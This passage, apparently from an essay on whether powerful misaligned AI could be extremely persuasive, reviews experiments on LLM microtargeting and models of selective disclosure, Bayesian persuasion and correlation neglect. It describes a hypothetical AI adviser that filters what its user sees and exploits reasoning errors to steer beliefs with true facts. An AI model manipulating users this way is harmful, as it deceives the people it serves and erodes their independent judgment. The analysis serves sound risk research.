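Moore and colleagues also tracked real people's beliefs during conversations with GPT-5, usually four turns long, by asking participants to rate their agreement after each of its messages. A statistical method sorted 84 of the conversations into two groups. In one group, people ended up only about 4% of the scale closer to GPT-5's side. In the other, they ended up about 44% closer, with most of the movement coming early and some of it reversing later. The two groups may not be distinct types of person, because such methods can divide people into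 groups even when the differences between them are gradual. But the early jump and partial return don't fit a model in which every new fact adds as much as the last. Four turns are too few to tell what would happen over months.

A persuader who can choose whom to talk to can also use the difference between the two groups. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the American organisation Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Predicting who will respond can therefore gain votes even when the message stays the same.

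Finally, a persuader might control what else the listener reads. An AI assistant that summarises documents, sorts messages and answers questions can influence which objections its user ever sees. If the same system also advises her colleagues, she may hear its conclusions from several people who seem to have reached them independently. The 2026 essay argues that this control matters more than clever rhetoric. The system would be the user's most useful adviser, so she would have good reasons to trust it, and ignoring it would put her at a disadvantage against rivals who listened to it.

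In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader objected that politicians already depend on technical advisers who have their own biases. The reader argued that these advisers have influence but nobody would call them extremely persuasive, and that democracies have survived them. The author answered that human advisers can't reach as many decision-makers, and that politicians still do most of the important thinking themselves. The reader accepted that people would be tempted to defer to much more capable systems, but called this deference to competence rather than persuasion. Under either label, a user who defers to a selective source can end up with the beliefs the source prefers, and that result matters more to the question of a ceiling. But this power comes from the system's position and track record, and an equally good predictor without them might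 achieve far less.

### Experiments with personalised messages

Researchers have tested a weak version of the predictor by giving a persuader some information about each listener, with mixed results. The best-known test without AI-written text measured how much a campaign gains by choosing the right advertisement for each voter. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, Ben Tappin and colleagues showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill or universal basic income. They used the results to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on each person. Then they showed more than 5,000 new people the advertisement the model chose for them, the one that had done best overall, or a random one.

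The targeted advertisements were up to 70% more effective than the best single one. But almost all of this gain came from using one characteristic, such as party affiliation, and adding as many as three more brought no further benefit. The gain also differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment. David Rand, one of the researchers, said targeting is "clearly not mind control". A 70% gain is small in absolute terms when the original effect is small. If the best single advertisement moves people 4 points, a targeted one would move them about 7.

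More information about people sometimes makes targeted messages more effective. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* examined messages encouraging people to buy efficient light bulbs. It estimated that targeting based on twenty characteristics would lower the average energy intensity of the bulbs people chose to 1.84, from 1.88 with the best single message. Using only ten characteristics would achieve about a quarter of that improvement.

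Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues, some for a general audience and others tailored with up to nine facts about the reader. On average, the general messages moved people 6.2 points and the tailored ones 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the general messages did clearly better, at 11.9 points against 7.3. Each extra fact about the reader added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

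Messages that GPT-4 tailored to the wrong characteristics moved people only 3.1 points. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found something similar for charity appeals. Wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worst, while correctly personalised ones raised more than general ones in one study but not in another. A persuader can therefore lose more from a bad guess about the listener than it gains from a good one, so accurate forecasts are especially important.

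In conversation, personalisation seemed at first to work much better. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate topic before and after. The odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher against GPT-4 with personal information than against a human without it.

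That figure combines two changes, from human to GPT-4 and from no personal information to some. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The gain from personalisation is the ratio of 1.81 to 1.22, an increase of about 49%. The original article reported this gain as statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected range is from a 3% decrease in the odds to a 128% increase, so the experiment is compatible with no benefit from personalisation or with a very large one. Other researchers still cite the 81% as the effect of personalisation alone, including in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction.

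Larger or repeated tests of personalisation have mostly found little benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments in which AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. It found no evidence that tailored or interactive messages worked better than one general message. A later study of conversations with nearly 77,000 people also found that personalisation added little.

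Studies that match messages to people's psychology have had more favourable results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote messages to suit traits such as personality and moral values. Across seven sub-studies, these messages influenced attitudes and intentions more than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small but consistent benefit from matching political advertisements to personality, and estimated that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. That could decide a close election, though it only slightly raises the chance of persuading any one person.

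The estimate also counts people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement as persuasive enough, even though they may not have changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes these outcomes, noting that in recent experiments on charity conversations, changes in an AI system's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

Telling people about the targeting doesn't seem to protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings to personality-matched political advertisements in three studies. Participants still rated the matched advertisements more persuasive than the others. Source vigilance should have made them more careful once they knew the message was tailored to them. However, these studies also measured ratings.

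### Why these experiments are a weak test

None of these persuaders was close to a superhuman predictor. GPT-4 had at most nine broad facts about each reader, while an assistant that someone has used for years may have seen their letters, purchases and worries about their job. GPT-4 also wrote its messages from one set of instructions and, unlike the persuader in the illustration, didn't generate a million drafts and choose among them. The persuader in the advertising experiment did choose, but from a limited set of videos. In most of these studies, the persuader had a single message or a few minutes and got no feedback on whether it had succeeded.

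Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. GPT-4 may have misjudged what people with a given set of characteristics believe. It may have known the typical view of each group but treated all its members alike, producing stereotyped messages that put readers off. Better prediction could fix either problem. The third explanation is that the best case for a policy is much the same for everyone, in which case even a perfect model of each reader would help little. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the experiment doesn't rule out effective personalisation by AI, and describe its result as a possible lower bound.

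Average results can also hide strong effects on a minority. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no effect on average but mobilised particular subgroups. A predictor that could recognise such people in advance would have a larger effect on them than the average suggests.

Still, the experiments are some evidence against the strongest version of the worry. If simple characteristics could reveal large differences in how people react to the same message, crude targeting should produce large gains, and adding a second or third characteristic should help more than it did in the advertising study. Any large differences must therefore depend on things that age, party and personality scores don't capture, such as a person's experiences, friendships and private reasons for holding a view.

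Learning about these would be hard even for a very capable system. Rand notes that a company selling goods online sees whether each customer buys, while a political campaign rarely learns how anyone voted. A persuader that talked with its listener every day would get much better feedback, but it can tell her a fact for the first time only once. It never sees how she would have reacted to a different fact at that moment, so it has to infer this from her other reactions and from people who resemble her. When a person's reactions depend more on her own history, predicting them is more useful, but the system can learn less about her from other people's reactions.

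## What selection can do in theory to careful and careless listeners

How much a communicator can sway a listener by choosing among true statements depends on how the listener reasons. Economists have modelled several kinds of listener mathematically, starting with one who makes no mistakes. She knows what the communicator wants, realises that it chooses its statements accordingly, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

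### How silence gives a seller away

Suppose a seller knows the quality of his used car, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. He can prove it with an inspection report or say nothing, but he can't forge a report. The buyer offers a price equal to the quality she expects.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their reports. Once they do, silence means the car is a 3 or worse, so the buyer expects a 2 and the seller with a 3 shows his report too. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, so the seller with a 2 also shows his. Only the seller with a 1 gains nothing by showing his report, so the buyer can infer from silence that the car is a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

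In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. He may be as vague as he likes but can't say anything false. Because he can always reveal everything, he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. Her estimates are therefore never too low. If she reasons correctly, they are also right on average, so they must all be right.

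In Milgrom's model, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be. A persuader would gain nothing by hiding facts from such a listener, so choosing which true facts to share would be useless.

### When a persuader can still withhold facts

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Listeners can seldom do this. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives two standard reasons why unravelling stops early: disclosure may be costly, and the listener may not know whether the communicator has any information.

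If the car's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and proving it costs the seller the equivalent of 5 points, sellers with cars below 10 keep quiet. The buyer expects a silent seller's car to be a 5, so a seller with a 9 does better by staying silent than by proving it and being left with 4 after paying for the proof.

The buyer's doubt about what the seller knows can have a larger effect. Suppose some sellers have no report and can't prove it. A seller with a bad report can then stay silent and pass for one of them, so the buyer's best estimate of quality when a seller is silent is an average over both groups. Sellers with reports show them only if the quality is above that estimate.

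| Chance that a seller has a report | Sellers hide reports showing a quality below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |

The buyer is still right on average about silent sellers, but she overestimates those who are hiding a bad report and underestimates most of those who have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a fund with a private trial period of unknown length. A manager with poor early returns can present a shorter record and let investors think the fund started later. Similarly, a person listening to a system that has read millions of documents can't tell how many relevant facts it has left out.

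Unravelling can also fail when the listener has only a few options. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) point out that the seller of a very good product may not care whether the buyer can tell it from a mediocre one if she will buy either way. Suppose the buyer takes the car only if she expects its quality to be at least 60. If every seller proved his car's quality, 40% would make a sale. But every seller whose car is above 20 can truthfully say "it's at least a 20". The average quality of those cars is 60, so the buyer accepts and 80% of sellers make a sale. A more suspicious buyer could take "at least a 20" to mean exactly 20, and sellers would again have to disclose everything. The model allows both outcomes. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies which facts a sender can hide in this way.

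A communicator may also stay silent because it doesn't know what the audience wants to hear, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes. A job applicant might leave out her political volunteering if she can't guess the interviewer's views. A superhuman predictor would have less reason to hold back, because it could tell which listeners would welcome each fact.

Finally, the listener may not have time for all the facts. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of them. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst she has seen.

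Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, applied the idea of limited attention to advertising tailored to each person. A ski resort, for example, may tell parents about family activities and younger users about parties. In their model, a product has two features, and the seller can find out how much a buyer would value each but has room to mention only one. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the buyer, and the seller mentions one worth 8. A careless buyer assumes that the other is average and estimates a total of 13. A careful buyer realises that the other feature must be worth less than 8, guesses 4, and estimates 12. On average over many such products, the careless buyer's estimate is 1.7 points too high and the careful buyer's is correct.

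The careful buyer learns more from the seller's choice than from a feature picked at random. In this example, the best feature accounts for 75% of the variation in the product's total value to her, compared with 50% for a random one. Hoffmann and colleagues show that careful receivers benefit from selective disclosure under a wide range of assumptions about how the values vary, though a firm without competitors may take the benefit back through personalised prices. Better prediction of what people care about can therefore help listeners who allow for it, though it can mislead those who don't.

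### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much a persuader could gain from a listener who reasons perfectly and knows that the persuader designed the evidence to influence her. In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

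The prosecutor decides in advance how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to question. He must report the result truthfully to the judge, who knows how he investigated. If the investigation revealed nothing, the judge would always acquit. If it always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time.

The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result is incriminating, the judge correctly calculates a 50% probability of guilt and convicts. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty.

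The judge's average posterior probability of guilt is still 30%, because it is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the rest. The prosecutor succeeds by making her posterior exactly high enough for her to convict in as many cases as possible. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, no better than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

The prosecutor gains only because the judge must choose between two verdicts. If she could set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever the prosecutor did.

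The same arithmetic applies to one careful listener who will act only when her belief reaches a certain level. The chance of getting her to that level can't exceed her prior divided by the level, because otherwise her average posterior would be higher than her prior.

| Listener's prior | Belief she needs before acting | Highest chance that she acts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |
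| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender could not gain more from a careful listener under any other rules of communication. She is therefore easy to persuade when she is nearly ready to act, but very hard to persuade when she initially finds a claim absurd.

### What the ceiling leaves open

The probabilities in the table are the listener's own. Before hearing any evidence, she can't expect her belief to rise, because if she did, she should already have raised it. But a communicator who knows more can often predict whether it will rise or fall. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge is unsafe, and an engineer has an inspection report showing serious cracks. She thinks such a report almost certainly doesn't exist, but the engineer knows that it does and that it will convince her.

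A system that knows far more than its listener might have many such reports. Despite the ceiling, it could therefore change a careful person's mind about many subjects, provided she was wrong about them to begin with.

Selection is less effective for false claims than for true ones. In the prosecutor's example, the judge's belief in guilt always rises to 50% when the defendant is guilty. When he is innocent, it reaches 50% three times in seven and otherwise falls to zero, for an average of 21%. If a listener understands how the evidence is produced, her belief in a false claim can't rise on average, even if her prior was badly wrong. A persuader may still get her to act on false claims quite often if she was already close to acting. He can also mislead her in a single case if he knows enough about it. For example, a prosecutor who has seen an innocent man's incriminating test result knows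 that the judge will convict him.

### Why the prosecutor needs to commit himself

The judge convicts at a 50% probability of guilt only because she knows that the prosecutor ran this one investigation and would have reported any result. Suppose he could secretly run it twice and show her only an incriminating result. An innocent defendant would then get at least one incriminating result 67% of the time instead of 43%. If she knew he ran it twice, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result would be only 39%, and she would acquit, so the freedom to hide results would leave the prosecutor with no convictions unless he changed the investigation.

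Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that law or custom sometimes provides the necessary commitment. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling anyone. Such rules don't always work. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a finding that only 41% of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

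Several recent papers ask whether a persuader can do as well without full commitment. Titova and Zhang study a sender who already knows the truth and can make any true statement, however vague. They find that this sender can do as well as a committed one if the committed sender has a best plan that leads to one definite action in each situation and never leaves the sender worse off than revealing everything. The car seller who says "at least a 20" meets both conditions. His 80% success rate is the most even a committed seller could achieve, since the average quality of the cars sold has to reach 60.

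The prosecutor's plan fails because it treats innocent defendants differently by chance. If he knows only whether a defendant is guilty, no true statement covers the guilty and exactly three-sevenths of the innocent. He could make the same statement about every innocent defendant, so the judge would stop believing it and convict only the 30% whom the prosecutor can prove guilty. With more detailed facts, the prosecutor could find a description that fits the right mixture of guilty and innocent people. A persuader with very detailed knowledge may therefore need less commitment.

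Dai and colleagues consider a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and disclose only the results it likes. The listener doesn't know how many experiments the sender can run. The prosecutor loses nothing in this version, because the judge already convicts at 50% and no further evidence could change her mind about someone she knows is innocent.

An adviser who wants a client to invest as much as possible can do worse. Suppose she invests nothing if the chance of success is below one-third, two units if it is from one-third to two-thirds, and three units if it is higher. At a 50% chance, the adviser would be tempted to run a decisive test in secret and show her the result only if it was good. She knows this, so when he shows her nothing, she suspects the result was bad. Dai and colleagues prove that the adviser can't get the full benefit of commitment when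 the client is sufficiently unsure how many tests he can run. If she knows the exact number, he can show her that many results to prove he has hidden none.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more favourable result for the persuader, who in their model runs every experiment in private. For example, suppose a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopts it only if she becomes at least 75% sure it is good. The company can run one test half the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on. A good product always passes the test and a bad one passes 20% of the time. The company shows her one pass if it gets any. If she knew it had run only one test, a pass would make her 83% sure the product is good. Because she allows for hidden failures, it makes her exactly 75% sure, which is enough for her to adopt. The company sells two-thirds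 of the time, as it would with full commitment, but it has to use a stricter test than a committed company would.

The two papers differ partly over how a listener may treat evidence she didn't expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she may draw any conclusion from it, however pessimistic, which discourages the persuader from departing from the plan. Dai and colleagues require that conclusive proof convince her even when it comes as a surprise. Both results concern how close a persuader can get to the ceiling in the table when the listener can't watch the search, and neither raises that ceiling.

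### Listeners who take a selected record at face value

There is no such limit for a listener who ignores selection altogether. As the pool of thirty facts showed, a persuader with enough facts on each side can lead her to almost any conclusion.

An opposing advocate can sometimes, but not always, correct the false impression that selective evidence creates. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) studies a listener who simply averages the evidence she sees while two advocates argue for opposite conclusions. Suppose a fifth of the studies of a policy find a benefit of 9 and the rest find 4, so the true average is 5. If one side presents only 9s and the other presents an equal number of 4s, she estimates 6.5, even though every figure is accurate.

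Now suppose each study has its own slot, which stays empty if its owner withholds the result. One side reports only its 9s, which fill a fifth of its slots, and the other reports only its 4s, which fill four-fifths. The listener sees one 9 for every four 4s and gets the correct average of 5 without allowing for selection. This remedy fails if an advocate can use its empty slots for its best findings.

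### Counting one source many times

A listener can also go badly wrong when the persuader hides nothing from her. Suppose the judge receives two reports of the prosecutor's investigation and doesn't realise that the second merely repeats the first. Treating dependent evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*. An incriminating result shifts her log odds of guilt twice as much as it should, so the prosecutor can use a weaker investigation that incriminates more innocent people. His maximum conviction rate is 76%. With ten copies, it rises to 94%, and it approaches 100% as the number of copies grows.

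Repetition works here because the prosecutor wants the same verdict every time. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a sender with a harder task, making the listener believe the opposite of the truth. The listener initially gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a 50% probability, and the sender succeeds if the listener ends up giving the wrong answer a probability of at least two-thirds.

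With one source, the sender succeeds at most a third of the time, because a source must be right two-thirds of the time to make the listener two-thirds confident. Adding copies of that source can't raise the success rate above half, because any result that favours "yes" must occur more often when the answer is yes.

The sender does better by arranging for sources to disagree. For example, suppose there are three sources, each right two times in three. When the answer is yes, all three report yes half the time, and the other half, one reports yes and two report no. The listener correctly judges how reliable each source is but treats them as independent, so she lets one yes cancel one no, and the remaining no makes her two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. The sender swaps yes and no when the answer is no, and so fools her half the time.

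With ten sources, each right 60% of the time, the sender arranges for all ten to be right in a third of cases. In the other two-thirds, four are right and six are wrong, and that margin of two makes the listener 69% confident of the wrong answer. With a thousand sources, each right 52% of the time, the same method misleads her in about 95% of cases.

| Sources | How often each is right | How often the listener believes the opposite of the truth |
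|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 95% |

Weak sources give the sender more freedom because they can be wrong nearly half the time and still be as accurate as stated. The listener expects a thousand independent sources to split in a certain way, and a slight departure from that split can change her mind. Levy and colleagues prove that as the number of sources grows, the sender can give her any belief it chooses in each situation, with a probability approaching 100%.

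A listener who understood how the sources were arranged would never be fooled. With three sources, she would know that a unanimous answer is always right and that the minority is right when they split. A listener who is fooled is wrong only about how the sources relate to one another, but that mistake is enough to deceive her almost completely, even though the sources together give her perfect information.

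Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. The sender designs all the sources together, commits to the design, and can use as many sources as it likes. The listener takes in every report and weighs each one correctly, but doesn't suspect any connection between the sources. A persuader choosing among existing facts has much less control. It can't decide that six studies will be wrong whenever four are right, though it may be able to find a group of studies that share a flaw.

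Simple repetition is a more realistic threat, since it needs only one result and several outlets that report it. A listener who suspects that the reports overlap limits its effect too. If she never gives matching reports more weight than two independent ones, the prosecutor's conviction rate stays at 76% however many copies she sees.

### Supplying an interpretation

People often agree on the facts but disagree about what the facts mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) studied a persuader who offers no new facts, only a way to interpret the ones the listener already has. The listener accepts this interpretation if it explains the facts at least as well as her own does.

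Suppose an investor starts out thinking that a fund is equally likely to be good, beating the market in 75% of years, or poor, beating it in 25%. The fund trailed the market for five years and then beat it for three. If she treats all eight years alike, she gives it a 10% chance of being good. Her adviser reminds her that a new manager arrived three years ago. He suggests that the fund was poor until then and that only the last three years show what it is like now. Under his account, the chance that the fund is now good is 96%, and the record is about 25 times more likely than under hers. If she judges the two accounts only by how well they fit the record, she adopts his.

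Her mistake is to ignore how he found the account. Funds often change their managers, strategies and fees, so an adviser can usually find some event just before the good years began. An account devised after seeing the record will often fit it better than one held beforehand, whether or not the account is true.

The requirement to fit the facts still limits how far a rival account can move a listener. If her own account gave the facts an 80% probability, the rival must give them at least 80%, and a claim she had thought 10% likely can rise to at most 12.5%. Facts she expected leave little room for reinterpretation, but a long and detailed record leaves much more, because any such record was unlikely to turn out exactly as it did.

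A listener can protect herself by demanding more than a good fit with the data. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a sender chooses which variables to mention and proposes that one causes another. A naive listener accepts any causal story that fits the data on those variables, while a sophisticated listener accepts it only if the data rule out every alternative. Suppose people who take a supplement live longer, and the seller doesn't mention that they are also richer. The naive listener concludes that the supplement works. The sophisticated listener doesn't need to think of wealth to reject the claim, because a correlation alone doesn't establish which variable causes the other. Her standard would also make her reject many true causal claims.

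*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) shows that choosing which facts to disclose and choosing how to frame public facts are mathematically the same problem, and that this problem is computationally hard in the worst case. Fifty facts form about 10¹⁵ possible sets, and a fact that helps by itself may hurt in combination with others, so a persuader that picks the best fact at each step could miss the best set. This is a modest obstacle, because the persuader only needs a set that works, and ordinary cases may be much easier than the worst. The listener faces the same difficulty, since she would have to search just as widely to find a rival interpretation herself.

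### How much suspicion is enough

Real listeners are somewhere between perfectly careful and perfectly trusting, so it matters how quickly the persuader's power falls as the listener becomes more alert. In the earlier example, each fact is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Suppose the listener initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. She thinks the communicator is probably showing her a fair sample, but allows a small chance that it is picking only favourable facts from a huge pool.

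To a careful listener, each favourable fact is evidence for the claim, but also evidence that the speaker is selecting facts, because a fair sample usually includes some unfavourable ones. Eventually the evidence of selection outweighs the support for the claim, and further favourable facts lower her belief in it.

| Her initial suspicion that the communicator is picking | Favourable facts that persuade her most | Highest belief she reaches |
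|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 65% |
| 1% | 5 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 92% |
| None | No limit | Approaches 100% |

With a 10% suspicion, twelve favourable facts in a row would leave her at 50.5%, almost where she began. The persuader therefore loses most of its power if she is even slightly suspicious and reasons consistently from that suspicion.

A clever persuader can avoid making the listener suspect that the facts were picked. If the claim is false, a pool of 75 facts will contain about 30 favourable ones. The persuader shows all 30 along with 20 unfavourable ones, the mixture a fair sample would contain if the claim were true. A listener who expects a biased communicator to show only favourable facts then rules out picking and becomes 98% confident in the claim. If she had given a 10% chance to this particular trick, she would have been only 67% confident.

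A persuader can therefore use true statements to lead a listener to almost any belief only if she makes a mistake that doesn't shrink as the evidence accumulates. She may never consider the kind of selection the persuader is using, count every repetition as new support, or keep accepting whichever explanation fits best. One such mistake is enough, even if she reasons perfectly otherwise. A superhuman predictor's greatest advantage over her would be knowing which of these mistakes she makes.

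## Whether people notice that evidence has been selected

In laboratory games, people allow for selection, but usually by too little. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured the shortfall with a game about an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The urn held balls marked A, B, C or D. If it was red, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and if it was yellow, those percentages were reversed. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show a few of those balls to a listener but couldn't change the letters on them. The listener then stated how likely the urn was to be red. The experimenters paid listeners for accuracy, but paid senders more the higher the listener's guess, whatever the true colour.

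A sender could show at most either one or three balls, and had drawn either exactly as many as this limit, ten or fifty. Both players knew the limit and the number drawn. The 414 students played 30 rounds each, and after every round they saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had drawn. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, when the players had had time to learn.

Most senders chose favorable evidence. When they had no more balls than they were allowed to show, they often held back bad ones and showed only about two-thirds of the number allowed. When they had ten or fifty to choose from, they nearly always showed as many as they could and picked good ones. Across all versions, 56% of senders made the most selective choice possible in at least four rounds out of five.

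Listeners noticed when evidence had been selected and gave it less weight. When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, listeners put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is exactly right for an A drawn at random. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, they put it at 64%. But fifty draws from a yellow urn will include at least one A 99.5% of the time, so if every sender showed an A whenever possible, the correct estimate would have been 50%.

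In every version, however, a minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided showing As when it was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to mislead anyone. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, 17% behaved like this, and they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the selective majority. Because of these senders, an A was still some evidence of a red urn, and the best guess was above 50%. The last column of the table compares listeners' guesses with the best response to what senders actually did.

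| Balls drawn | Balls the sender could show | Average grade shown (A = 4, D or hidden = 1) | Listeners' guesses too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.31 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 1 | 3.63 | 11.7 points |
| 50 | 1 | 3.61 | 10.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 2.27 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 3 | 3.24 | 5.3 points |
| 50 | 3 | 3.54 | 12.1 points |

Errors of 10 or 12 points are modest, but they depend partly on the senders' scruples. If a persuader had none, each A would be weaker evidence, but listeners might trust it as much as before. The game also can't show how errors build up over a long conversation, because nobody saw more than three balls.

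Letting senders show more evidence helped listeners only when the pool was small. With ten balls drawn, the correlation between the urn's colour and the listener's guess was 0.26 when senders could show one ball and 0.62 when they could show three. With fifty drawn, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Requiring senders to show the maximum number of balls would also make little difference in the larger pools, because senders there already showed almost that many.

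### Reading silence as average news

Silence should be the easiest kind of selection to interpret. Jin, Luca and Martin used a game in 2021 to test whether unravelling happens in practice. A sender sees a secret number and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing, and a listener tries to guess it. The sender earns more when the guess is high. In theory, the listener should take silence to mean the lowest number.

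According to Farina and Leccese's *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025), Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones, and benefited because listeners weren't suspicious enough of silence. Players in this version of the game didn't learn the outcome after each round. When they did, the mistake tended to fade.

Farina and Leccese based their own experiment on this game, with numbers from 1 to 5. Senders with a 1 or a 2 revealed it only 16.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% across all numbers. If all five numbers came up equally often, silent senders had a 1 or a 2 nearly four times in five, so a sensible guess would have been about 2. Listeners guessed close to 3, the average of all the numbers, as if silence were unrelated to the number.

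In a second version, senders had two secret numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected this to help listeners, because someone who reveals a 4 and stays quiet about the other number is clearly hiding something. Senders also predicted more suspicion, and they revealed their 1s and 2s twice as often as in the first version, 33.4% of the time. But listeners' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3. Senders revealed more low numbers because they overestimated their listeners. Listeners would lose this protection against a persuader who could predict them accurately.

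### Forgetting what is not on the screen

Listeners might fail to allow for hidden evidence because they can't work out the correction, or because they never think about what is missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one of the drawn numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. It added numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three.

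In one round, participants first saw a 150, and most guessed high. The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110, and withheld two numbers. Since it would have shown any number above 100, each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. Counting each as 70 gives an estimate of 110, which happened to be the true average. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The median participant said 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one. Their median answer was 110, although they had no more information than the others.

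Participants had to answer questions about the computer's rule correctly before they could start, so they knew which kind of numbers it was leaving out. Across three versions of the task with 224 participants, about a third mostly gave the correct answer. Another 51 people, or 23%, mostly answered as if the hidden numbers didn't exist. Most of the others followed no stable rule, but they also tended to lean towards the visible numbers.

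These figures describe how people respond to a computer with no motive to mislead them, so they don't measure how many people a salesman would mislead. They suggest that an average error can hide large differences between listeners. Farina and colleagues found that a mixture of fully careful and fully trusting listeners could also explain the errors in the urn game. If a quarter of an audience takes selected evidence at face value, a persuader who could identify those people could shift their beliefs much further than those of the audience as a whole. But only 53% of Enke's participants answered consistently enough to be classified, so finding the trusting ones might be difficult.

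Enke then tested why people ignored the hidden numbers. In one version, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so there was no selection to correct for, and participants knew the average of the possible values. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see. In another pair of versions, any hidden number had to be a 70 whenever the participant's first guess was high. Correcting for the hidden numbers was equally easy in both, but one version used visible numbers that were harder to add up, such as 104, 128 and 136. People neglected the hidden 70s more often in that version, even though they spent longer on the task. This suggests that the arithmetic took up attention they might otherwise have used to ask what was missing. A persuader might get a similar effect by giving a listener many accurate but complicated facts.

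An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut participants' errors by about half. Participants who first did six practice rounds, and learned the true average and their earnings after each, still made errors as large as everyone else's. In many versions of the urn game, by contrast, listeners became more sceptical over the session, possibly because they saw every ball the sender had held, while Enke's participants learned only that their estimate was off. In ordinary life, people who discover that they were wrong seldom also learn which facts somebody left out.

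### When a weak fact counts against the speaker

People are sometimes so suspicious of a speaker that weak evidence for his claim makes them believe it less. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may become more confident that the defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have presented it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*.

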